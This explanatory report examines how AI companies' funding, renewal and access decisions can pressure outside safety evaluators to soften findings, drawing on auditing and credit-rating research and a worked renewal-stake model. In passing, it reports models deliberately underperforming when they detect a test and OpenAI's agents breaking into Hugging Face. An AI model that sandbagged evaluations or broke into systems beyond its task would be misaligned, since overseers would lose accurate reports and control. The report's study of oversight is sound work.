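# Funding withdrawal as pressure on AI safety evaluators

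## Who pays AI evaluators and what companies supply

AI safety evaluators are organisations outside the companies that develop advanced AI models. They test those models, or review how a company manages their risks, and report their conclusions. The field is new and small. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, put the number of organisations at a few dozen worldwide. All evaluators need a company's cooperation to test a model it has not released, and some also take fees from the companies they examine. A company that pays an evaluator and dislikes its conclusion can end, reduce, delay or decline to renew its funding. An evaluator that expects such a funding withdrawal has a reason to soften the conclusion beforehand.

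In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator, examined the argument with the help of non-public material from Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published that May, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR takes no fee for such work, and Anthropic later gave it more access. If METR had charged a fee, it would have known while writing that the company it was criticizing would decide whether to pay for next year's review.

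### Testing from outside and from inside

Most evaluation consists of giving a model questions or staged scenarios and analysing its responses. Some tests measure what the model can do, such as break into computer systems or help someone build a biological weapon. Others look for misbehaviour, such as lying or taking actions that nobody assigned. Evaluators also review a company's own methods. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives an example from the release of gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download. OpenAI had trained a version of it to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. It then asked outside assessors to criticise the method, since few organisations beyond the large developers could have repeated the experiment. A bad result from an evaluation may lead a company to add safeguards,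 disclose the behaviour or postpone a release.

An evaluator with ordinary interface access sends prompts to a model and reads its responses, through much the same connection that customers use. The company chooses which version of the model to offer and for how long. METR had this kind of access for its first tests, of GPT-4 and an early Claude, and asked readers not to regard them as audits in a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Non-disclosure agreements covered everything, so METR had no right to report its findings to anyone outside the companies. It could neither train GPT-4 further nor test the final version that OpenAI released.

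An embedded evaluator has staff working inside the company with nearly the same access as its employees. They can examine training data, incident records, the systems that monitor a model's internal use, and engineers' recollections, none of which they could examine by prompting the model. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic gave six METR employees this kind of access in October 2026, with company hardware, office space and internal systems roughly equivalent to those of its own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

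The line between the two arrangements is not sharp. Early in 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems to find weaknesses. That summer, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit went to OpenAI to investigate. They had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

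### Fees, investors, governments and donors

Fees from the company being evaluated are the income most directly exposed to withdrawal, and Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, depends on them for its work at Anthropic. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Faculty's employees would embed with it to test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. CNBC (2026) reported that Anthropic, citing the urgency of the work, will fund Accenture's contribution directly. Accenture also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools in large businesses. NPR noted that the two firms' press releases did not address the potential conflict of interest. Anthropic could reward or punish the evaluator through either relationship.

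Anthropic has written that funding should in the long term come from "pooled or government sources" rather than direct payment. A month after the Accenture announcement, it added in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The French technology site Clubic contrasted that requirement with the direct payment to Accenture and questioned how independent the arrangement is. Accenture's size may protect the firm from the loss of one client, but it gives less protection to the unit whose staff do the evaluating, and a small nonprofit has no such protection.

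Investors fund Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests of how well models perform industry-specific tasks. It announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during the year. Such funding lets an evaluator turn down fees for now, but investors eventually expect revenue. If that revenue comes mainly from AI developers, the evaluator will still become financially dependent on them.

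Governments fund their own evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI says it works with both as outside experts. AI companies cannot cancel these bodies' budgets, but they can refuse them access to a model unless the law requires it.

It is less clear whether OpenAI pays Apollo Research and Transluce, two evaluators that began work inside the company in November 2026. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project by a team of six and a history of joint research with OpenAI. Apollo also offers a product called Watcher. Transluce is a nonprofit with an independence policy and a software tool, Docent, for analysing the behaviour of AI agents. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week first engagement. OpenAI's stated policy is to offer compensation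 to every outside assessor, but it adds that some decline and does not name them.

### METR's finances

METR is funded by donations and does not accept money from companies. It states on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, and it told CNBC that it took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. METR's rules, set out in *Why donate?*, also bar it from accepting donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct.

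METR announced in its *Updates* on 14 August 2026 that it had received commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. It plans to spend the money on work including risk assessments, investigations of AI incidents, tests of companies' monitoring systems and the study of AI that speeds up AI research. In all of 2024, it received $13.6 million in contributions, according to the tax filing that CNBC cites.

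The rise is large, but the two figures measure different things, because a commitment may pay out over several years. For example, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced an earlier award of about $17 million for METR from a collaborative funding initiative, out of some $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND. That award is bigger than all the contributions METR reported for 2024, so at least part of it must belong to other years. Even spread over several years, $71 million is a lot of money for an organisation with fewer than 50 full-time staff, which makes it easier for METR to keep refusing company fees.

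The Argentine outlet El Destape names the Sijbrandij Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts among METR's donors. It also mentions organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Critics have objected to the ties between some of those donors and Anthropic, a separate concern from dependence on fees.

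### What companies supply besides money

An evaluator that refuses money from AI companies can still depend on them in other ways. METR has disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free use of compute-intensive products give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

Access to models is the most important thing companies supply. For the study that METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and told it how they used those models within the company. OpenAI has given evaluators early checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before its release, and versions with fewer safeguards, so that testers can see abilities the safeguards would hide. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Reading this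 can reveal that a model is deliberately performing badly because it has detected a test.

Companies also provide computing credits or free tokens (the units of text by which they meter use). They share some of their own test results and sometimes agree not to keep data from the evaluator's tests. An embedded evaluator also needs desks, secure computers, internal tools and hours of employees' time. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

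Only the company can also give evaluators time with a model before its release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the model Astra before its public release. It narrowed its assessment to fit that schedule, then received four days. SecureBio reported this in a disclosure under AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions for evaluations. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

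Donors can pay for computing power, but they cannot supply unreleased models. In its list of assessments, METR labels its 2025 studies of DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models with freely downloadable versions, "No company involvement", while it labels its evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models "Partnership". An evaluator that wants to examine the most capable closed models before release has to stay on good terms with the companies that hold them, whoever funds it.

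### The embedding pledges of 2026

Within a few weeks of the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and OpenAI had both publicly committed to embedding independent evaluators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the pledge on 12 September 2026 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which also called for slower development of advanced models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched it the same day and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published four areas that it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

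On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary and does not specify who would pay the evaluator or how much the evaluator would see.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR followed on 15 October. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR may publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic divides the scheme into three tiers, and SecureBio and Faculty began with less access and weaker publication rights than METR.

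OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Their assignments are narrower than Altman's promise had suggested. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in one large training run. Von Arx objected that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two seem free to talk to employees, chosen from a list that OpenAI approves. OpenAI answered that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

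### Which payment terms are public

OpenAI's general policy, published in November 2025, is the fullest public statement on payment by either company. Under it, evaluators may receive direct payment, credits for using OpenAI's models, or both, and no payment is "ever contingent on the results of a third party assessment". This rules out paying less for a worse finding. However, the policy does not promise the evaluator another contract, and withholding one is the easiest way for a company to show its displeasure with a result.

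Less is public about the embedded arrangements. Anthropic has disclosed that it pays Accenture directly, but CNBC and Clubic report neither the fee nor the conditions for ending or renewing the contract. METR has refused payment for its work at both companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has headings for scope, the on-site environment, dispute resolution, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication, but none for payment. Mother Jones compared the four agreements and found that assessors had different levels of time and access, but it reported no fees.

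Contract language may partly explain why little is public about what AI companies pay evaluators. OpenAI has published illustrative excerpts from its agreements with outside testers, and one defines confidential information to include "the terms and conditions of this Agreement". An evaluator bound by that wording could not reveal its fee or any renewal clause without OpenAI's consent.

More information is public about planned evaluations than about payment. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes OpenAI's plans for a second Transluce assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with deeper access than the first. OpenAI and Transluce describe this as a shared intention. A further METR study of OpenAI's monitoring systems also awaits agreement on its scope. OpenAI will probably see Transluce's first results before it has to decide whether to go ahead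 with the second assessment.

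## Why cutting support is tempting, and how the threat changes a report

An evaluator's finding can cost a company far more than the evaluator's fee. Suppose an evaluator discovers, a week before a planned release, that users can easily get past a model's safeguards. The company must either delay the release, losing sales and giving competitors time, or go ahead despite a warning that may become public. This is an unwelcome conclusion, meaning one that the company disputes or that hurts it. The finding may also attract regulators. By October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission had opened an industry-wide probe into AI developers, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A critical report by someone with access to internal records would give such investigators a place to start.

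Investors may react too. A listed company's share price can fall, and a private company may have to accept a lower valuation when it next raises money. In an extreme case from financial reporting, a correction that lowered Enron's reported profits by $650 million set off the energy company's collapse (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*). An AI evaluation affects a company's accounts less directly, so its effect on investors is probably smaller and harder to predict.

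### What a company gains by withdrawing, and what restrains it

A company that withdraws funding from an evaluator cannot undo a published report, but it can look for a friendlier evaluator for the next one. Companies that choose their own auditors similarly have reason to prefer a firm likely to approve their accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends standard contract terms for AI audits partly to prevent this kind of shopping around.

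Withdrawing support from one evaluator also warns the others. In such a small field, news of a cancelled contract travels quickly. Other evaluators will then expect to lose funding if they criticise the company, so the company may receive gentler reports from organisations it never threatened. However, the news can also reach journalists and the company's own staff.

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how awkward that publicity can be. OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak up. OpenAI disputed this account and announced the next day that it was finalising contracts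 with outside assessors. The dispute concerned employees rather than an evaluator's funding, but a company that cut off a critic's funding would face similar questions.

The company also needs someone whose word outsiders will accept. Dario Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). If Anthropic wants competitors and governments to believe that it has slowed down, it would hurt itself by driving away the people who could confirm that. Gyges doubts that this incentive is enough, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. OpenAI's arrangement is also voluntary, and thezvi credited the company for starting its assessments when nobody was forcing it to.

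These restraints work best against an open, abrupt cancellation and less well when a company lets a contract expire and cites changed priorities. Outsiders will find that explanation hard to disprove, and it may be true.

### DeAngelo's argument about future fees

Financial auditors have long worked under similar pressure, since the companies they audit hire them, pay them and can fire them. The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo analysed the consequences in 1981. Her argument is based on the fees an auditor expects in later years, so it applies even if the fee for the current audit is fixed.

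Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, set out the argument in DeAngelo's *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation* (1981). An auditor's first year with a client costs more than later years because the auditor has to learn how the client works. Auditors competing for a new client therefore bid less than the first year's cost, a practice known as low balling, and expect to recover the difference from later fees. A quasi-rent is the amount by which those later fees exceed the costs the auditor could avoid by dropping the client. If the client leaves early, the auditor loses the remaining quasi-rents and may never recover its first-year loss, so the client can use the threat of leaving as leverage.

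Embedded evaluators probably make a similar investment. They spend part of a first engagement learning one company's internal tools, records and monitoring systems, and much of that knowledge is of little use at another company.

DeAngelo answered her own worry by arguing that an auditor with many clients has more to lose by favouring one of them, because the others may leave if they find out. The future fees from those clients therefore act as a "collateral bond" against cheating, and DeAngelo's *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981) concluded that larger audit firms should be more independent. Arruñada's *Audit Quality* (2000) similarly treats income from a diverse set of clients as the key private incentive for good auditing.

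Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown the learning curve in auditing to be significant. A local office could also have reason to please a client that hardly matters to the firm as a whole. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, measured clients by their sales and found that the largest client of each of the five biggest accounting firms made up less than 0.2% of the total for all the firm's clients. Within a local office, the average client made up about 8% of the office's total.

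Yet Reynolds and Francis found no such leniency. They checked whether the auditors of 2,439 US companies in possible financial distress had issued a going-concern report, a published warning that a company might not survive another year. Clients that were large relative to their auditor's local office were more likely to receive the warning. They concluded that auditors' fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighed their wish to keep the fees. They assumed that auditors treated smaller clients objectively, so their comparison cannot detect leniency towards all clients.

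The result is evidence against the idea that dependence on fees always softens reports, but AI evaluators have less of the protection that Reynolds and Francis describe. Investors who rely on a company's accounts can sue its auditor for enormous sums, whereas few people yet make comparable financial decisions based on an AI evaluation. Evaluators are also small. Brundage and colleagues estimated that Apollo Research had 15 to 20 employees. In other fields, one client typically may provide no more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees, but Brundage and colleagues question whether AI evaluators could meet such limits when there are so few leading AI companies. An evaluator with one dominant client has little other income to lose if it is caught softening a report.

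### Calculating the renewal stake

DeAngelo's reasoning can be reduced to comparing two amounts. The first is the renewal stake, the expected future income an evaluator loses by reporting an unwelcome conclusion instead of a welcome one. The second is the expected loss from getting caught softening the report.

Suppose a company decides each year whether to renew an evaluator's contract. The table defines the quantities involved and gives invented example values.

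| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| m | Yearly surplus: income from the contract minus the costs of doing the work | $1.5 million |
| d | Discount factor: today's value of a dollar received next year | 0.9 |
| p1 | Chance of renewal after a welcome conclusion | 0.9 |
| p0 | Chance of renewal after an unwelcome conclusion | 0.4 |
| q | Chance that someone exposes the softening | 0.2 |
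| L | Loss to the evaluator if that happens | $10 million |

Let V be the value of holding the contract at the start of a year. The evaluator earns m that year. If its conclusion is welcome, it then has a chance p1 of holding the same contract next year, which is worth d × p1 × V today. So V = m + d p1 V, which rearranges to:

V = m/(1 − d p1)

A welcome conclusion this year leaves the evaluator with expected future income of d p1 V. An unwelcome one leaves it with d p0 V. The renewal stake is the difference:

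d(p1 − p0)V

Softening pays when this stake exceeds qL, the chance of exposure times the loss from it.

In the example, V is $1.5 million divided by 0.19, or about $7.9 million. The renewal stake is 0.9 × 0.5 × $7.9 million, or about $3.6 million. The expected cost of exposure is 0.2 × $10 million, or $2 million, which is less than the stake, so the evaluator gains financially by softening the report. The stake is more than twice the yearly surplus because one unwelcome conclusion puts many future years of income at risk.

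Now suppose the contract contains a non-retaliation clause, which forbids the company from withdrawing funding because it disagrees with the evaluator's conclusions. If the clause raises p0 to 0.7, the stake falls to about $1.4 million and honesty becomes more profitable than softening. With these numbers, the clause has to raise p0 above about 0.62, but it does not have to make renewal equally likely after good and bad news. If it raised p0 only to 0.6, softening would still be slightly more profitable.

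The evaluator receives the current year's fee whatever it reports, so that fee is not at stake. A promise never to make payment depend on results, such as OpenAI's, therefore leaves the main incentive in place. Brundage and colleagues similarly note that an auditor paid regardless of its findings may still believe that future work or access depends on what it finds.

### What the calculation leaves out

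The formula for V assumes that all later conclusions are welcome. If the evaluator expected every later conclusion to be unwelcome and reported each one honestly, the contract would be worth only about $2.3 million to it. The stake this year would then be about $1.1 million, and the evaluator would be better off reporting honestly even without a clause. The contract is worth more to an evaluator that expects to soften its future reports, which gives it more reason to soften the present one.

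The other assumptions are that the surplus stays the same each year, that a company that declines to renew never comes back, and that softening a conclusion always makes it welcome. Another is that the evaluator knows the probabilities, which in practice it has to guess. The nearest evidence on the gap between p1 and p0 comes from studies of companies that dismiss their auditors. In one favourable AI case, Anthropic gave METR more access after METR criticised it.

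The calculation also assumes that the evaluator cares only about money. Many people work for evaluators because they want to prevent harm, which gives them a reason to report honestly. A reputation for honesty may also attract donors, but criticising one company may deter others from hiring the evaluator.

Other business with the same company, such as Accenture's partnership with Anthropic, can greatly increase an evaluator's financial stake. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen is the usual cautionary example. It earned millions from consulting for Enron while auditing its accounts, and Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that it ignored signs of fraud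 rather than upset a valuable client. However, researchers disagree about whether consulting fees generally bias audits.

### Where softening can enter a report

An evaluator can soften a report without writing anything false, for example by narrowing the scope of its tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator that expects to find trouble in a company's internal use of a model could agree to examine only the version meant for release. Its report might be accurate, but it would omit the most serious problem.

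The choice of tests leaves similar room for judgment. A model that fails a hacking task in ten attempts may succeed in a hundred, or with better software tools, so the evaluator has to decide when to stop. An evaluator hoping to find nothing alarming can stop early and truthfully say that it ran out of time.

The evaluator then has to compare the results with a threshold. If a model completes 45% of a set of dangerous tasks, the evaluator must decide whether that is a serious capability. It could use the company's own standard, but Brundage and colleagues note that companies often set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk and describe their safeguards vaguely. Reporting that a model is below such a threshold may reassure readers more than it should.

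Wording can change the impression an experiment leaves. "We found no evidence that the model hides its aims" and "our tests would probably have missed a model that hides its aims" may both be true of the same experiment. An evaluator under pressure might put the first sentence in the summary and the second among the limitations near the end.

Finally, the evaluator can delay publication. Companies have good reason to ask for time to fix a weakness before attackers learn of it. But a report published after the model's release can no longer affect the decision to release it.

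Each of these choices can have an innocent explanation, and the company may have imposed some of them. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. They add that public information rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding. The value of q in the formula is therefore likely to be low.

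### Why nobody has to make a threat

The pressure from contract renewal depends on what the evaluator believes will happen. A company might say nothing and have no intention of punishing criticism, yet still receive softened reports, because the evaluator has seen another organisation lose a contract or knows that renewal is at the company's discretion. Brundage and colleagues describe this as implicit pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardise future access to models.

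The evaluator need not intend to mislead anyone either. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues argue that most professionals do not notice how conflicts of interest affect their judgement. People with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence that supports it and examine contrary evidence more critically. An evaluator might accept a reassuring result the first time but rerun a test with an alarming result several times to look for errors, and regard the extra checks as careful work.

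*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) describes an experiment with 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Each read five difficult accounting cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the rest imagined that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the second. The cases were hypothetical and the auditors had no money at stake, so the difference came from imagining a different client.

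A second experiment used small payments and participants who were not professional auditors. Some participants advised the buyer of a fictional company, and others advised the seller. They then privately estimated the company's value and earned a bonus if they came close to an independent expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by only about $130,000.

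Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman also varied how the advisers earned their money. Some received a fixed fee, some received a share of their client's gains, and others hoped the client would reward them with future business. The payment method had no significant effect on the private estimates. This limits the renewal-stake calculation, because even advisers on a fixed fee were biased towards the people they served. But the payments were only a few dollars, so the experiment is weak evidence about an evaluator whose staff would lose their jobs without a renewal.

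Personal relationships may add to the financial pressure, or put pressure on evaluators even without it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, as Gyges noted. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises evaluators' ties to the industry more broadly, citing Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics before co-founding the evaluation organisation Guidelight. Such ties do not prove that any particular report is biased, and people who have worked at AI companies may be better at finding problems there.

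Small concessions can also accumulate. In their 2006 article, Moore and colleagues describe an auditor who accepts a borderline accounting practice one year. The next year the client goes slightly too far, and objecting would require the auditor to explain its earlier approval. By the fourth year, the auditor and client are both hiding what they have done. An AI evaluator that accepts a generous safety threshold for one model could face the same difficulty with a more capable successor.

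Timing makes this worse, because disappointing a client brings trouble soon, while exposure may come years later or never. Moore and colleagues cite research showing that people often risk a larger, uncertain loss to avoid a smaller, certain one. Some evaluators may therefore soften a report even when honesty would be the better financial choice because qL is greater than the renewal stake.

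## Evidence that unwelcome findings cost evaluators support

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in a CNBC interview what happens to an auditor whose report looks unfavourable to a company: "Is my business going to dry up?" The record of AI evaluation offers no answer yet, because there appears to be no public case of an AI company ending an evaluator's funding over the evaluator's conclusions. The disputes reported in the press by late November 2026 concerned access, redactions and employees' contact with outsiders.

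AI companies have had few opportunities to retaliate by withdrawing funding. METR published prominent criticism of Anthropic and a damaging account of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, but it takes no fees from either company. Anthropic's directly funded arrangement with Accenture began only in September 2026, so there has been little time for a serious disagreement, let alone a renewal decision. Confidentiality terms might also stop an evaluator from revealing that it had lost a paid contract.

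### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

The closest event involved a company's own employees. OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on. Korbak and Balesni linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators, while OpenAI cited its rules on sensitive information.

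The dismissals followed a leak investigation, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI dismissed them.

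Some contact with Greenblatt was for work. METR had hired him as a contractor to help analyse the logs of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said he wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack as well as on Signal. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable, and that he removed company secrets before sharing his draft. Greenblatt denied being the source of any leak to The Information.

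OpenAI has explained the firings only in general terms. Its research leaders wrote on 9 October that the investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described in public, and that the company does not dismiss employees for raising concerns (reproduced in The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the sole reason. OpenAI also cited a "pattern of misconduct" without publishing details (The Hans India, *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*).

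Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed OpenAI had really fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

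Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that she had received the access for recruiting and later asked the company to remove it. They said she then opened a sensitive email by accident and reported the mistake within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves its reason for dismissing Wang unclear.

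The public evidence does not settle which account is right. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi sharply criticized the company but accepted that legal and ethical constraints could stop it from explaining even a good reason. The researchers know what OpenAI told them, but they have to infer why it acted. They have suggested more than one motive, because they were both campaigning for readable reasoning and working with outsiders.

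### What happened to METR afterwards

All three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as a pretext to end its work with METR. People inside the company had already disagreed over METR's access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, and Korbak objected that METR would not see enough. OpenAI eventually allowed a limited inquiry.

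On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who had talked to safety groups or oversight bodies, and requested answers by 13 November. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers", which conflicts with OpenAI's account.

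OpenAI kept METR, naming it on 16 November as one of its four embedded assessors. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, according to thezvi, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". Balesni recalled that outside auditors were already negotiating over small improvements in access and scope during the week he left, so the narrower scope should not be taken as punishment for the Hugging Face report or as a result of the dismissals.

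OpenAI also had reasons to keep METR that were unrelated to tolerance of criticism. California sued the company the same week. The state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Cutting off the evaluator that had investigated the best-known of those incidents would have looked very bad.

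OpenAI dismissed its own employees, citing a suspected leak, and continued working with METR. It was not paying METR, so it had no funding to withdraw. Neither side has shown that the dismissals resulted from METR's conclusions rather than from how employees communicated with outsiders.

The dismissals may still have reduced another kind of support, the help employees give evaluators. Wang said she worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", The Hans India reported. If employees share less, an embedded evaluator may produce a weaker report even with the same budget and formal access.

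### Companies that change auditors after a bad opinion

Financial auditing has a much longer record. Thousands of companies publish an auditor's opinion in standard wording every year, and listed US companies must disclose when they change auditors. Researchers can therefore test whether companies change auditors after bad news, such as a qualified opinion, in which the auditor accepts the accounts except for a stated problem.

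Chow and Rice (1982), in *Qualified Audit Opinions and Auditor Switching*, found that US companies in the 1970s changed auditors more often if they had received a qualified opinion. But among the companies with qualified opinions, those that switched were no more likely to get a clean opinion the following year than those that kept their auditor.

The higher rate of switching after qualified opinions is only a correlation. A company with troubled accounts may be short of cash and want a cheaper auditor. It may have new managers who prefer a firm they already know. Sometimes the auditor resigns because a troubled client exposes it to lawsuits. Any of these could raise the rate even if no company punished its auditor.

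*Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (Lennox, 2000) disputed the finding that companies fail to obtain better opinions by changing auditors, arguing that earlier researchers had made the wrong comparison. The dispute matters because an auditor has less to fear if clients gain nothing by leaving. Suppose, in an invented example, that 100 companies change auditors after a bad opinion, and 60 of them receive another. If 60 out of every 100 companies that stayed also receive another, switching looks useless. But if the companies that switched were in worse condition, and their old auditors would have given 75 of them another bad opinion, switching spared 15 companies.

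Lennox used data on listed UK companies from 1988 to 1994 to estimate how a company's finances, its previous audit opinion and a change of auditor affected its next opinion. He then predicted that companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often if each had made the opposite choice about whether to switch auditors. He concluded that companies successfully shop for opinions.

Lennox's result covers companies that kept their auditors as well as those that changed them. Some apparently stayed because a new auditor would have been harsher. A long, untroubled relationship between an AI company and an evaluator could have the same explanation, so renewal alone does not show that the company tolerates criticism. However, Lennox had to estimate the opinions companies would have received if they had made the other choice. If companies that switched had also improved their accounts in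 ways his data did not capture, he would have mistaken real improvement for successful opinion shopping.

Who decides whether to dismiss an auditor also seems to matter. In *Audit Committee Characteristics and Auditor Dismissals Following "New" Going-Concern Reports*, Carcello and Neal (2003) examined US companies that had received a new going-concern report. Companies were less likely to dismiss the auditor if the audit committee, the group of directors that oversees the auditor, was more independent of management, knew more about corporate governance and owned less of the company's stock.

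Companies that appoint independent directors may also be better run in other ways, so the committee may not be the only cause of the pattern. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if some managers want to punish bad news and independent directors stop them. At an AI company, it would matter whether the executives who lose out when a release is delayed also decide on the evaluator's next contract.

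None of the three studies shows that auditors softened their opinions to keep a client. An auditor dismissed over an unfavorable opinion must have been willing to issue it. Consistent with this, Reynolds and Francis found that auditors were, if anything, stricter with the clients that mattered most to their local office.

### Bond ratings after issuers began to pay

Research on credit ratings gives more direct evidence that payment affects conclusions. A rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Standard and Poor's charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had already made that change.

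Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and Standard and Poor's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While Standard and Poor's still charged investors, its ratings were lower on average than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Improving corporate finances would not explain this, because they should have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too.

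The increase was larger when Standard and Poor's could expect higher fees from the issuer or when the bond had lower credit quality. The conflict of interest was stronger in these cases because the agency had more to gain or the issuer had more reason to want a generous rating.

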